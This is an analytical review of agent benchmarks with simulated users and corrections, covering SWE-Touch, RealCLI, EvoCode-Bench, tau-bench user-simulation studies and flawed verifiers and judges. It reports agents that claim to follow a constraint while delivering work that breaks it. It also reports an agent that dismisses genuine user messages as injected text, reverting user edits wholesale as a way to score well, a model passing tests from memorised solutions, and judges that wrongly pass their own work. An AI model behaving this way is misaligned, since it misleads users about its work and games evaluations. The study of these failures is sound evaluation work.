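Tan and colleagues took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and prepared an edit for each that looks reasonable but conflicts with the task. The procedure has four stages:

1. Three models attempt the task alone. The researchers pick out the lines that the runs edited in common or, failing that, the lines they read in common.
2. A separate agent built on GPT-5.5 receives the issue, the accepted fix and the tests. It writes a small edit near those lines, of the kind a confident but mistaken developer might make.
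3. The tests run on three versions of the code. They must fail with the user's edit alone, pass with the accepted fix alone, and fail with both together.
4. When the agent under test reads or changes the chosen lines, the harness applies the edit and sends a message in the user's name. It does this up to three times, putting the same edit back if the agent has removed it.

This produced edits for 192 tasks, and the remaining eight have only messages. Of the 192, 150 passed all three checks. In the other 42, the accepted fix no longer applied cleanly on top of the user's edit. The edits average 7 changed lines, compared with 13 for the accepted fixes.

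GPT-4o writes the messages, playing a user who sincerely believes the edit is right. The user is friendly at first, then firmer, and by the third message insists that the agent stop reverting the code.

One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. When a developer renamed a certain kind of record, Django saved the change to the default database even if the record was in another one. The correct fix is to specify the right database in the save command. The user's edit, placed just above that command, makes the function exit early for every database except the default. With both changes, the save command is correct but never runs for the other databases.

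### Which models coped

Across nine models, the wrong edits lowered the resolve rate by an average of 7.7 percentage points. For tasks that a model solved alone in most of its three runs, the last column of the table gives the share that it still solved in most runs with the edits.

| Model | Alone | With wrong edits | Change in points | Solved tasks still solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | −1.8 | 96.0% |
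| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | −1.3 | 95.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | −4.8 | 90.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | −4.3 | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | −9.5 | 78.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | −6.0 | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | −11.0 | 81.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | −13.8 | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 57.2% | 40.7% | −16.5 | 60.8% |

Chance could explain the smallest drops. With the edits, GPT-5.5 failed eight tasks it had solved without them, but it also solved seven it had failed. Across all nine models, however, 215 tasks went from solved to unsolved and only 71 went from unsolved to solved.

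The average drop was smaller on longer tasks, at 4.9 points on 25 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 3.4 points on 25 from DeepSWE. Several models had almost no successes on DeepSWE to begin with, so their scores could barely fall. Opus 4.8, which was barely affected on SWE-bench Verified, fell from 56% to 46% on DeepSWE, a difference of five runs out of 50.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether any outside change would disrupt an agent. They gave seven of the models a helpful edit, a small step towards the correct fix, and the average resolve rate changed by 0.1 points. Wrong edits lowered the same models' average by 7.2 points. The helpful edit arrived only once and the wrong one up to three times, but this difference probably matters little, because in a smaller test with four models, one wrong edit lowered the rate by an average of 4.0 points and three lowered it by 4.6.

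### Whether agents re-read the changed code

Tan and colleagues examined 526 failed runs on tasks that the same model had solved alone. In 63.3% of them, the agent left the user's mistake in place, and the conflicting code was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent replaced the code with something else that was wrong, and in 11.6% it repaired only part of the problem.

These agents had many opportunities to notice the edit. In a sample of 90 runs, the median agent issued 17 read commands, 5 edits and 1 test after the user's last change. The counts cover all files, so they don't show how often agents re-read the changed one. But re-reading it wasn't always enough. In the Django task, GLM 5.1 made the correct fix and then printed the whole file, including the user's early exit. It ran some tests, left the early exit in place and failed. Both MiniMax models also checked the file,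 concluded that the fix was in place and failed in the same way.

Reading more also didn't reliably lead agents to act against the last edit. In the sample, GPT-5.5 removed or worked against it in 90% of its runs. Kimi K2.6 did so in 80%, but used more than three times as many read commands. Agents still failed in 18 of the 64 runs in which they removed or worked against the edit.

### Obedience or judgement

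The user in SWE-Touch is always wrong, and the verifier still checks the original issue. An agent therefore fails if it keeps the user's edit, even though the user's latest message demanded that. A low score could mean that the agent was too obedient or that it didn't notice the conflict.

Comparing the effects of messages and edits suggests that obedience is the smaller part of the problem. When four models received only the messages, their scores changed by between −2 and +3 points, which could be chance in one run of 200 tasks. When they received only the edits, with no message asking them to keep anything, all four scores fell. MiniMax M2.7 lost 9.5 points with edits alone and 12.0 with both. Agents may still defer to edits without a message, since they may treat unexplained code as deliberate.

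In some runs, the agent does defer to the user's edit. In a task from the astronomy library Astropy, GPT-5.5 inspected the user's change and wrote that it wanted to build on that change "without accidentally reverting anything". It kept the wrong code and failed the task.

Claude Opus 4.8's high score is also hard to interpret. In one Django run, it described the user's messages as text injected into the output of its commands, and ignored them. It wrote the correct fix but never removed the user's code, so three copies of the wrong block remained and the task failed. If Opus 4.8 often mistook the user for an attacker, it resisted the wrong edits partly because of how the messages reached it, and it might defer more to a user it recognised.

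An agent could do well on SWE-Touch by undoing every change the user makes. Opus 4.8 typically removed the user's edit with a command that restores the earlier file. The helpful edits wouldn't expose this habit, because an agent that can solve the task alone loses little by discarding a partial fix. The habit would be harmful with real users, who often delete or rewrite an agent's code because it is wrong. To test judgement, a benchmark would need to mix mistaken edits with edits that correct the agent, and fail an agent that undid the corrections. It would also need to give credit for telling the user about a conflict, but SWE-Touch's verifier can't detect when an agent does this.

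### A scripted user in RealCLI

In *REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the user's instructions are usually legitimate, and the difficulty is in fitting them together. Its 101 command-line tasks are built from logs of real use and include cleaning a dataset, configuring a service and building a small application. Each task has two versions with the same starting files and the same verifier. In one, the agent gets the complete specification and works alone. In the other, it gets an incomplete request, and a user simulated by GLM-5.3 supplies the rest.

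The user follows a script made up of information slices and probes. Each task has about 16 information slices, which are pieces of the specification that the user gives when the agent asks for them or plainly needs them. Each task also has six probes, which are planned situations that each test one kind of behaviour. In a probe, the user might forbid something early on and later make a request that tempts the agent to do it. The simulator can reword the slices but must deliver the core of each probe word for word, so that every agent faces the same test.

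The probes cover five dimensions:

- Understandability is whether the user can follow the agent's plans and results.
- Steerability is whether the user can interrupt and redirect the agent, and whether it keeps to earlier constraints.
- Observation and recovery is whether the agent checks the results of its actions and recovers from failures.
- Trust calibration is whether it is honest about risks, limits and unfinished work.
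- Safety is whether it leaves dangerous or unauthorised actions to the user's decision.

### Equal averages and changed results

Liu and colleagues ran 11 models in each of three harnesses. In Claude Code, the models passed an average of 47.4% of tasks alone and 46.8% with the user. But 36.5% of the paired results changed: 17.9% went from failure to success and 18.5% from success to failure.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the user's participation changes which tasks succeed. It probably does to some extent, but some results would probably have changed on a second run anyway, as with the tasks lost in InterruptBench. SWE-Together's published scores imply that, depending on the model, between 20% and 38% of tasks passed on one of its two runs and failed on the other. A similar amount of variation in RealCLI would account for most of the 36.5%.

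Gains were most common in data analysis and software engineering, where a message often supplied a detail that the agent had overlooked in the full specification. Losses were most common where a new request had to fit with existing constraints, because agents often treated the request as a replacement for the whole goal. In a web application task, Kimi K3 treated the user's late requirements as lasting constraints on one program, but Tencent's Hy3 added each as a separate feature, and its application no longer behaved consistently when rerun.

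The contrast is sharper in the probes. The table shows the share of cases in which agents met every checklist item for that situation.

| What the user does | What the agent must do | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the requirements several times | Follow the latest version in the final result | 98.8% |
| States a constraint early, then moves on | Keep to the constraint in later work | 54.4% |
| Gives instructions that conflict with each other or with standing rules | Point out the conflict or uphold the rule | 29.3% |

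The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because it usually requires the agent to say something unprompted. An agent that silently chose a sensible compromise would fail. The 44-point gap between the first two rows is better evidence, because both concern what the agent does with an instruction. Agents nearly always act on the newest request but often drop an older one that the user never withdrew.

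The agent failed at least one collaboration check in 91.0% of the interactive runs that passed the verifier. An agent could reach this rate while handling most situations correctly. If it got each of six situations right two-thirds of the time, it would fail at least one in about 91% of runs.

### Why the steerability score is coarse

RealCLI turns the checklists into a steerability score in three stages. A situation counts as passed in one task only if the agent meets every item. The agent's pass rate for that situation, across all the tasks that include it, then becomes all or nothing:

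score for a situation = 1 if the pass rate is at least 75%, otherwise 0

Steerability has 11 such situations in five groups: interruptions, clarification, disagreement, keeping constraints and handling conflicts. The steerability score is the mean of the five group averages.

Four of the groups contain two situations each, so reaching the 75% threshold in one situation adds 10 points. The conflict handling group contains three, each worth 6.7 points. All 33 combinations of model and harness scored 10, 20, 30 or 40 out of 100. Raising an agent's pass rate from 74% to 75% in every situation would raise its score from 0 to 100.

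The threshold hides progress and exaggerates small differences. If an agent improved from 20% to 70% at handling conflicts, its steerability score wouldn't change. But each situation about keeping constraints appears in about ten tasks, so passing one more task could raise the pass rate from 70% to 80% and the steerability score by 10 points. A 10-point difference between two agents is therefore weak evidence that one is easier to steer, and the underlying pass rates are more informative.

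The same rule affects the overall collaboration score, which averages the five dimensions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 53.5 in Claude Code and 14.6 in another harness, Terminus-2, although its task pass rates were similar (57.4% and 54.5%). The harness may have changed how the model dealt with the user, but the score would also fall sharply if several situations dropped just below 75%.

### Requirements that accumulate

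*EvoCode-Bench* tests whether an agent can keep a program working as the user adds requirements. It has 26 tasks with 5 to 15 rounds each, 227 in total. A round is one user message and the agent's work in response. The code and conversation carry over between rounds, and after each round a verifier tests all the requirements that still apply.

*Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt*, an article about the benchmark, describes a task in which the agent writes a tool that builds software components in the right order. In round 1, the user wants the tool to continue with unrelated components when one fails. In round 5, the user wants it to stop at the first failure, mark the remaining components as cancelled, and offer the old behaviour as an option. The new tests check this change along with the features from the earlier rounds.

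EvoCode-Bench labels each change as an extension, a correction or a conflict. Corrections adjust how the program should behave, and conflicts overturn an earlier rule. As in InterruptBench, the designers wrote both in advance, so neither responds to the agent's mistakes.

If the agent fails a round, the run ends and all later rounds score zero. The designers chose this rule because results from a broken program would reflect both how well the agent follows the next instruction and how well it repairs earlier damage. The benchmark therefore doesn't test recovery, and the user never tells an agent that it has broken a feature.

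### Two scores and two rankings

The benchmark has two measures of success:

- MT@4 measures continuous work. The agent attempts each task four times, always building on its own code. The task's score is the share of rounds completed by the attempt that got furthest, and MT@4 is the average over tasks. If the four attempts at an eight-round task complete 1, 2, 2 and 5 rounds, the score is 5/8.
- SR measures single rounds. For every round, the agent starts from correct reference code for all the earlier rounds and has one attempt. SR is the share of all rounds that it passes.

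| Model | MT@4 | SR | Tasks completed to the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0 | 76.7 | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0 | 78.9 | 34.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2 | 63.9 | 15.4% |

Opus 4.6 ranks first on SR but third on MT@4, possibly because its own code is a worse basis for later rounds than the reference code. But the rankings can differ even without this effect, because MT@4 depends on when a failure occurs. Suppose one agent fails only round 2 of an eight-round task, and another fails only rounds 7 and 8. The first scores 7/8 on SR and the second 6/8. In continuous work, the first completes only one round and scores 1/8, while the second still scores 6/8. SR also gives a 15-round task three times the weight of a five-round task, whereas MT@4 weights them equally.

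The gaps behind the difference in ranking are also small. Opus 4.6 leads Opus 4.7 by five rounds out of 227 on SR and trails it by the equivalent of fewer than three tasks out of 26 on MT@4.

The paper's further evidence that agents' own earlier work hurts their later results is weaker than it appears. The paper reports that models could solve 57.0% of the failed rounds when they started from the reference code. That percentage is based on 21,234 failed rounds, but the paper counts only 3,342 failed runs, and each run ends at its first failure. The other 84% of these rounds must be later ones that the agent never attempted. The average SR was between 52% and 57% in rounds 3 to 8, so a random selection of rounds would give a figure close to 57%.

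The paper also reports that the average pass rate falls from 46.7% in round 1 to 21.3% in round 5. The rate can't rise, because passing a round requires passing all the earlier ones. Of the agent-task pairs that passed the previous round, 78% passed round 2, 74% passed round 3, 85% passed round 4 and 93% passed round 5. The remaining pairs increasingly involve stronger agents and easier tasks, so these figures don't show that later rounds are easier or that each additional round makes the next one harder.

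### Corrections accepted and then lost

An agent can accept a correction in conversation without carrying it out. In RealCLI, when an agent failed to retain a constraint, the finished work violated it in 91.3% of cases. Among the cases whose checklists also covered communication, the agent passed every communication check 53.3% of the time. In those cases, the agent said the right things about the constraint but delivered work that didn't follow it, so a user who relied on its replies would have had no reason to object.

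An agent can also add the new behaviour and leave the old one in place. In EvoCode-Bench, this accounted for 14.9% of the labelled failures in rounds that overturned an earlier rule. In the build tool, for example, some components might keep running after a failure even though the agent had added the new "cancelled" status. Similarly, in SWE-Touch's Django runs, old code kept a correct new line from working, but that old code came from the user.

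In other cases, the agent makes the requested change but breaks something else. These regressions made up 2.4% of failures in rounds that only extended the program and 11.2% in rounds that adjusted existing behaviour. The failure labels in *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* don't support its claim that regressions are the real bottleneck, because unmet requirements made up between 72% and 90% of failures in all three types of round. That label covers both new requirements and older ones still in force, so it may include some that the agent had accepted and later lost. SWE-Interact has a separate label for forgotten requirements, which made up about a third of its failure labels.

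Agents seem to follow new constraints more reliably than ones that replace earlier constraints. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this when it tested 11 models on 100 programming tasks, with about seven user turns each and an average of 13 constraints per turn, such as naming rules, required tests or limits on code length. Compliance also fell as the session grew longer. The best model, GLM-5.2, broke about 20% of the constraints, and most models followed every constraint in fewer than 10% of turns. The second figure is low largely because each turn had so many constraints. An agent with an 80% chance of following each of 13 constraints would follow all of them only about 5% of the time. Few real users set so many rules at once. *SEQUOR* (2026) found a similar decline in compliance over 50-turn conversations in ordinary chat, so the problem isn't specific to code.

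Where the user states a constraint may also matter. Wen and colleagues found that, as sessions went on, agents kept following constraints in a project's policy file, which applies to the whole session, better than constraints in the user's messages. In EvoCode-Bench, the average MT@4 was 50.1 on tasks that kept their requirements in project documents and about 21 on the others. *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* attributes this difference to agents maintaining such a document, but the benchmark's designers put the requirements there. Only four tasks were of this kind, and they may have been easier. Giving the same correction once as a message and once as a line in the policy file would be a simple way to test whether location matters.

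To show that an agent lost a correction, a benchmark must first establish that the agent applied it. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) describes a four-turn test that does this. The user asks for the code of a shopping cart, then tells the model to store all prices as whole numbers of the smallest currency unit, such as cents. The user then makes an unrelated request for a function that lists the three most expensive items, and finally asks for the complete code. The test counts only runs in which the model applied the price rule after the second turn, so a violation at the end means that the model lost the rule along the way. In this chat test, the model writes out all the code again. A coding agent that edits files could pass without remembering the rule by leaving the price code untouched, so a version for agents would need a later request that changes the same lines.

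## Checking the simulated user and the grader

An agent's score in a correction benchmark depends partly on the simulated user, which determines what feedback the agent gets, and the grader, which determines whether the result counts as a success. A fault in either can change the score even if the agent behaves exactly as before. Researchers have tested both, but the largest comparisons of simulated users with real people come from customer service.

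### People in place of simulated customers

τ-bench is a benchmark in which an agent changes airline bookings and shop orders for a customer played by a language model. The customer has a written goal, the agent has to follow company policy, and a verifier compares the final database with the expected one.

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in 165 of these tasks. Three separate groups covered every task. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations.

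The customers simulated by GPT-4o were easier to serve than real people. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15.3% of their messages, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. In one return task, a person answered a request for identification with "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three turns.

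Zhou and colleagues combine such differences into a User-Sim Index. For each behaviour, they compare the model's rate *M* with the human rate *H*:

closeness = 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

GPT-4o's closeness to people on politeness is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The index averages four behaviour scores, a score for how well the simulator reproduces the agent's success rates, and a score for how well it reproduces people's ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models weren't reliably closer to people.

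Of the behaviour scores, reaction to errors matters most for correction, but it is also one of the weakest measures. It counts expressions of frustration, accusations and changes of approach in all of the user's messages, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. GPT-5.1 scored 88.1 and people scored 93.5, so GPT-5.1 used such language about as often as people did, but it may not have objected to the same mistakes.

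Asking for more human behaviour didn't solve the problem. In a test on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but showed emotion less often. It expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, up from 7%, while humans did so in 6%. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Errors by difficulty and by group

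*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined which tasks and people the simulators misrepresent. The researchers ran each of τ-bench's shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, grouped the tasks by number of successes, from none to five, and picked three from each of the six groups. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then completed four tasks each with the same agent.

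Their main measure is a calibration error, the average gap between the two success rates:

calibration error = Σ *w*ᵢ |humanᵢ − simulatedᵢ|

Here *i* is the difficulty level and *w*ᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. For American participants the error was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three out of five simulated runs.

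Some of this gap would appear even with a perfect simulator, because an agent that fails a task five times in a row would probably succeed sometimes in further runs with the same simulated customer. The net bias is also much smaller than 15 points, since the simulated average across the six levels is 50% by design and the American average was 45.2%.

The error was larger for some groups than for others. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34.

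| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |

With about 40 people per group, sampling alone would produce an error of roughly five points, so the differences between countries are uncertain. The difference between the two American dialects is better supported. Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for Standard American English speakers, with a calibration error of 11.7 points, and on 39.4% for African American Vernacular English speakers, with a calibration error of 20.3 points. The gap in success remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

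The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. The participants were acting out written instructions and could misread a goal that a real customer would know, so the role-play partly explains why success rates were lower with people.

Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to coding or web tasks. The error could even reverse. Their simulated customers made the agent's work easier by revealing too much too early, whereas SWE-Interact's user withholds requirements by design and may make the work harder than a real developer would.

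### Changing the persona or the model in SWE-Interact

Raghavendra and colleagues varied the persona of SWE-Interact's simulated user and the model behind it. Their neutral user has no persona and passes on requirements when the agent asks. In one session it put nearly the whole specification into its first message and approved the first version of the code. The table gives the resolve rates on the same 75 tasks.

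| Agent | Neutral user | Nitpicker played by Opus 4.7 | Nitpicker played by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.3% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.3% | 20.0% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.3% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 13.3% | 14.7% | 14.7% |

The persona nearly doubled the number of user messages for every agent except Kimi K2.6, and four of the five agents each solved two to five fewer tasks with it. Because these drops are small, the pattern across agents is more convincing than any single agent's result.

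Changing the model that plays the simulated user changes which agent ranks first. GPT-5.5 leads by two tasks when Opus 4.7 is the user, and Opus 4.8 leads by five when GPT-5.5 is the user. GPT-5.5 was also a much more thorough user. It sent Opus 4.8 an average of 12 messages per session, compared with 7 from Opus 4.7, and ran about 90 commands to inspect the code, compared with 19.

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the more thorough user leads to better final results, because the agent ends up with complete requirements. The table only partly supports this, since two agents improved, two got worse and one stayed the same. Opus 4.8's rise from 22.7% to 30.7% is six tasks, and each combination ran only once. In SWE-Together, about 22% of tasks passed on one of Opus 4.8's two runs and failed on the other. With that much variation, two sets of 75 runs with the same setup would typically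 differ by about four tasks.

Seshadri and colleagues found a similar spread. GPT-4o's success rate as the agent on τ-bench's 115 shop tasks ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Each figure is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the choice of simulator probably mattered.

### Why passing for human isn't enough

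Wu and colleagues tested whether SWE-Together's simulated user could pass for a person. Four annotators saw pairs of sessions, one with the real developer and one with the simulated user, and chose the one they thought was real. They made 312 judgements on 156 pairs and chose the simulated user 46% of the time, with a 95% interval of 40.5% to 51.6%. That interval includes the 50% expected from guessing, so the annotators couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

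The wording gave annotators little help in telling the simulated user from a real developer. *SWE-WhatIf* points out that the simulated user's instructions contain the real developer's later messages word for word, so a message can sound human and still be the wrong response to what the new agent has done. Silence about a mistake doesn't identify the simulated user either, since real developers also let mistakes pass. To judge whether the simulated user corrects as the developer would, an annotator would have to inspect the new agent's work and know which faults that developer cared about.

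*SWE-WhatIf* tests the two qualities separately. In the first test, a language model rates from 0 to 100 how closely each simulator's replies match the real user's in content and style. The second test compares an agent that repeats what the real user objected to with one that avoids it, and a good simulated user should favour the agent that avoids it.

| Simulated user | Similarity, one reply | Similarity, three replies in a row | Comparisons won by careful agent |
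|---|---|---|---|
| Given the goals only | 26.3 | 24.8 | 55.1% |
| SWE-Interact's design | 35.0 | 31.4 | 50.6% |
| SWE-Together's design | 51.3 | 40.4 | 55.6% |
| SWE-WhatIf's design | 53.2 | 44.9 | 66.3% |

SWE-Together's simulated user wrote single replies that were almost as close to the developer's real replies as SWE-WhatIf's were. However, only SWE-WhatIf's simulated user favoured an agent that avoids the developer's least favourite mistakes over one that makes them more often than chance would explain. A simulated user can therefore closely resemble the developer on a recorded conversation and still fail to tell the two agents apart.

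The simulators also made different mistakes. SWE-Interact's design asked for something earlier than the real user did in 53.4% of replays, and requested work the real user never wanted in 70.2%. SWE-Together's design was early in only 12.9%, but it was passive in nearly every replay and left something out in 35.4%. SWE-WhatIf's simulator requested unwanted work in 52.2%. The comparison isn't neutral, because SWE-WhatIf's designers also devised the tests and had to give SWE-Interact's design a new list of requirements drawn from the recorded sessions.

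Wu and colleagues have a check of their own, called Intent Coverage. A language model lists the separate requests in the original session and matches the simulated user's messages against them:

Intent Coverage = 0.70 × recall + 0.30 × precision

Recall measures how completely the simulated user expressed the original requests, and precision measures how much of what it said was in those requests. Scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.72 across the seven agents, which suggests that no agent got a much fuller account of the task than another. But the scores barely reflect timing, since a complaint made too early can still match the original request. A perfect score also isn't always desirable, because a realistic user has no reason to ask for something the agent has already done unprompted, and recall falls when the request is left out.

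*Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) has a similar gap in its comparison of simulated follow-up messages with those of real developers. Of 171 pairs, 59.65% contained the same requirements, 29.82% partly overlapped and 10.53% had nothing in common. The comparison leaves out 39 of the 210 replays because it covers only cases in which both the developer and the simulated user had something substantive to say. This excludes any replay in which only one of them objected, which is the kind needed to check whether a simulated user steps in at the right times.

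### WatchPoint and two human testers

Another approach is to test whether simulated feedback helps an agent as much as human feedback does. Yang, Yang and Liu (2026) tried this in *WatchPoint* using Web-Bench, a set of 50 web projects with 20 tasks each. When the agent's first attempt fails, two language models write short scripts that inspect the running website and its files. The agent receives the findings with the test errors and tries again. A finding might be that a page's `flex-wrap` setting is `wrap`, when the test expected `wrap-reverse`.

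In the types of project where the researchers enabled WatchPoint, the agent fixed 38 of 66 failed tasks (57.6%), compared with 45.1% when it had only the test errors. The 95% interval around 57.6% runs from about 46% to 69%, so the benefit of the extra findings is uncertain.

Two graduate students then took WatchPoint's place on a few simple projects. The agent fixed 44% of failed tasks with one student's feedback and 62% with the other's, averaging 54.5%. Yang and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that the simulation is realistic. The evidence is thin, because WatchPoint's 57.6% comes from 28 projects and the human figures come from a handful. On the four projects where both students could open the website, the agent completed 33 of 80 tasks with WatchPoint's feedback, 33 with one student's, 28 with the other's, and 25 with the test errors alone.

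The more successful student wrote specific observations, such as that a bar wasn't stacked at the bottom of the page. The other sometimes wrote only "I think it's fine", and with that student's feedback the agent completed only three more tasks than with the test errors alone. WatchPoint's feedback is never this vague, partly because its scripts start from the failing tests, which a real user wouldn't have. An equal repair rate therefore doesn't mean that the simulated user notices the same problems as a person or describes them the same way.

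More feedback can also hurt performance. With GLM-5, a stronger coding model, the share of tasks completed fell from 44.5% to 37.7% when a simulated user was added. Some scripts had inspected the wrong address or reported faults in working code. Variation between runs could also explain much of the drop.

### Tests that reject correct work

A verifier can be wrong even when the user's messages are perfect. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 didn't consistently solve them in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

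- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. For one task in the Python tool Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions. A correct solution with a different function name fails immediately.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One task in the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
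- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked, which were ones o3 found hard. It corresponds to 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed.

When solutions have leaked, a model can pass a faulty test from memory while another model with an equally good solution fails. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes.

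In a paired run, a task that no correct solution can pass will usually fail both with and without the correction. Such tasks make corrections look less useful than they are. If a correction raises the true success rate by 10 percentage points but 16% of the tasks are impossible to pass, the measured gain will be about 8.4 points.

SWE-bench Pro, the recommended replacement, has similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken and withdraws the company's recommendation. Of the 731 tasks, an automated review with a final human check found 200 broken, and a review by five engineers per task found 249. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an initial filter had flagged, so neither would have caught a fault that the filter missed. SWE-Interact takes a third of its tasks from SWE-bench Pro, but its researchers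 chose them by hand, so the share of broken ones may be higher or lower than 30%.

Web benchmarks have the same weakness. Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 runs that five web and desktop benchmarks had scored as failures. They judged 15.3% of these verdicts wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs the agent had done the task and the checker rejected it, and in 4.7% the task was broken. One WebArena agent was marked as failing even though it correctly listed the five posts in a forum's top ten that recommended a single book. WebArena's checker was wrong in 5 of its 23 runs, a sample too small for a precise rate. InterruptBench uses the quality-controlled WebArena-Lite, where errors may be rarer.

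The reviewers didn't always agree either. On 104 of the runs, including all those on which the two language models used as reviewers disagreed, reviewers judged from 7.7% to 20.2% of the verdicts to be wrong. Without screenshots, one model detected 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and the other detected 6 instead of 10.

### Tests that accept wrong work

Dong and colleagues reviewed only recorded failures, so their audit can't show how often a checker passes bad work. OpenAI's engineers found such cases in SWE-bench Pro. For 9.4% of its tasks, the problem they named most often was that the tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass.

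OpenAI gives 80.3% as the best result on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model must pass at least a third of the broken ones to reach that score, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or remembered solutions.

Tests that are too lenient are a particular problem for corrections. A user may object to something that the original tests never checked, such as an unwanted change to a database. The tests then give the same result whether the agent follows the correction or ignores it. Similarly, if the tests already accept an incomplete fix, an agent that finishes the work at the user's request scores no higher.

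People's judgements often differ from the verifier's. In the τ-bench study, Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had completed their task. Participants considered it successful in 70.6% of the conversations the verifier had marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed. A customer can't see the database and may not notice a wrong entry, so these disagreements aren't all verifier errors, but they do show that passing the verifier and satisfying the user are different outcomes.

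### Judges that favour their own family

Rubric judges avoid some of these problems because they can accept an unexpected solution, but they introduce a bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured it on coding problems whose correct grades were already known. They turned 5,685 unit tests into rubric items and asked 12 models to judge, without running the code, whether solutions met them. For each judge they calculated:

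self-preference ratio = (share of its own failed items it marks as passed) / (average share for unrelated models)

A judge that wrongly passes 3% of its own failed items and 2% of other models' has a ratio of 1.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.78 and GPT-5's was 20.15. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it was far more likely to miss a failure in its own work than in another model's. One possible reason is that a model that misunderstands a problem when writing code also misunderstands it when grading.

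The size of the bias depends on the task. On a second benchmark, which tests whether models follow simple instructions such as avoiding commas, only two of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

Judges can also favour models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that Claude and GPT judges tended to give higher scores to other models from the same family, although one small Llama model scored its own answers lower. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges ranked the same answers. Judges favoured their own answers by 1.22 places with a rubric and 1.26 without one, so the rubric made almost no difference.

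A grader's possible bias towards models from its own family matters for several measures in correction benchmarks. In SWE-Interact, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded how many of the user's goals each agent had addressed, including its own work and Opus 4.8's. Both models scored highly, but so did GPT-5.5, which is from another family. Family bias therefore isn't needed to explain the results, although the study has no second judge to rule it out. SWE-Together's fixed rubrics prevent a judge from tailoring the criteria to a favoured solution, but not from applying them leniently.

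Using a panel of judges from different model families helps reduce bias. Pombal and colleagues found that majority votes among five judges were at least as accurate as the individual judges and less biased, though some bias remained.

### Checks to run before trusting a score

A simulated user needs to be tested on when it stays silent as well as when it objects. The designer can test it on recorded moments when the real user objected and others when the user let the agent continue, counting both missed objections and false alarms. The careful and careless agents in *SWE-WhatIf* provide a second test, which works even when a new agent departs from the recording. If a simulated user can't distinguish those two agents, its corrections are a poor basis for ranking others.

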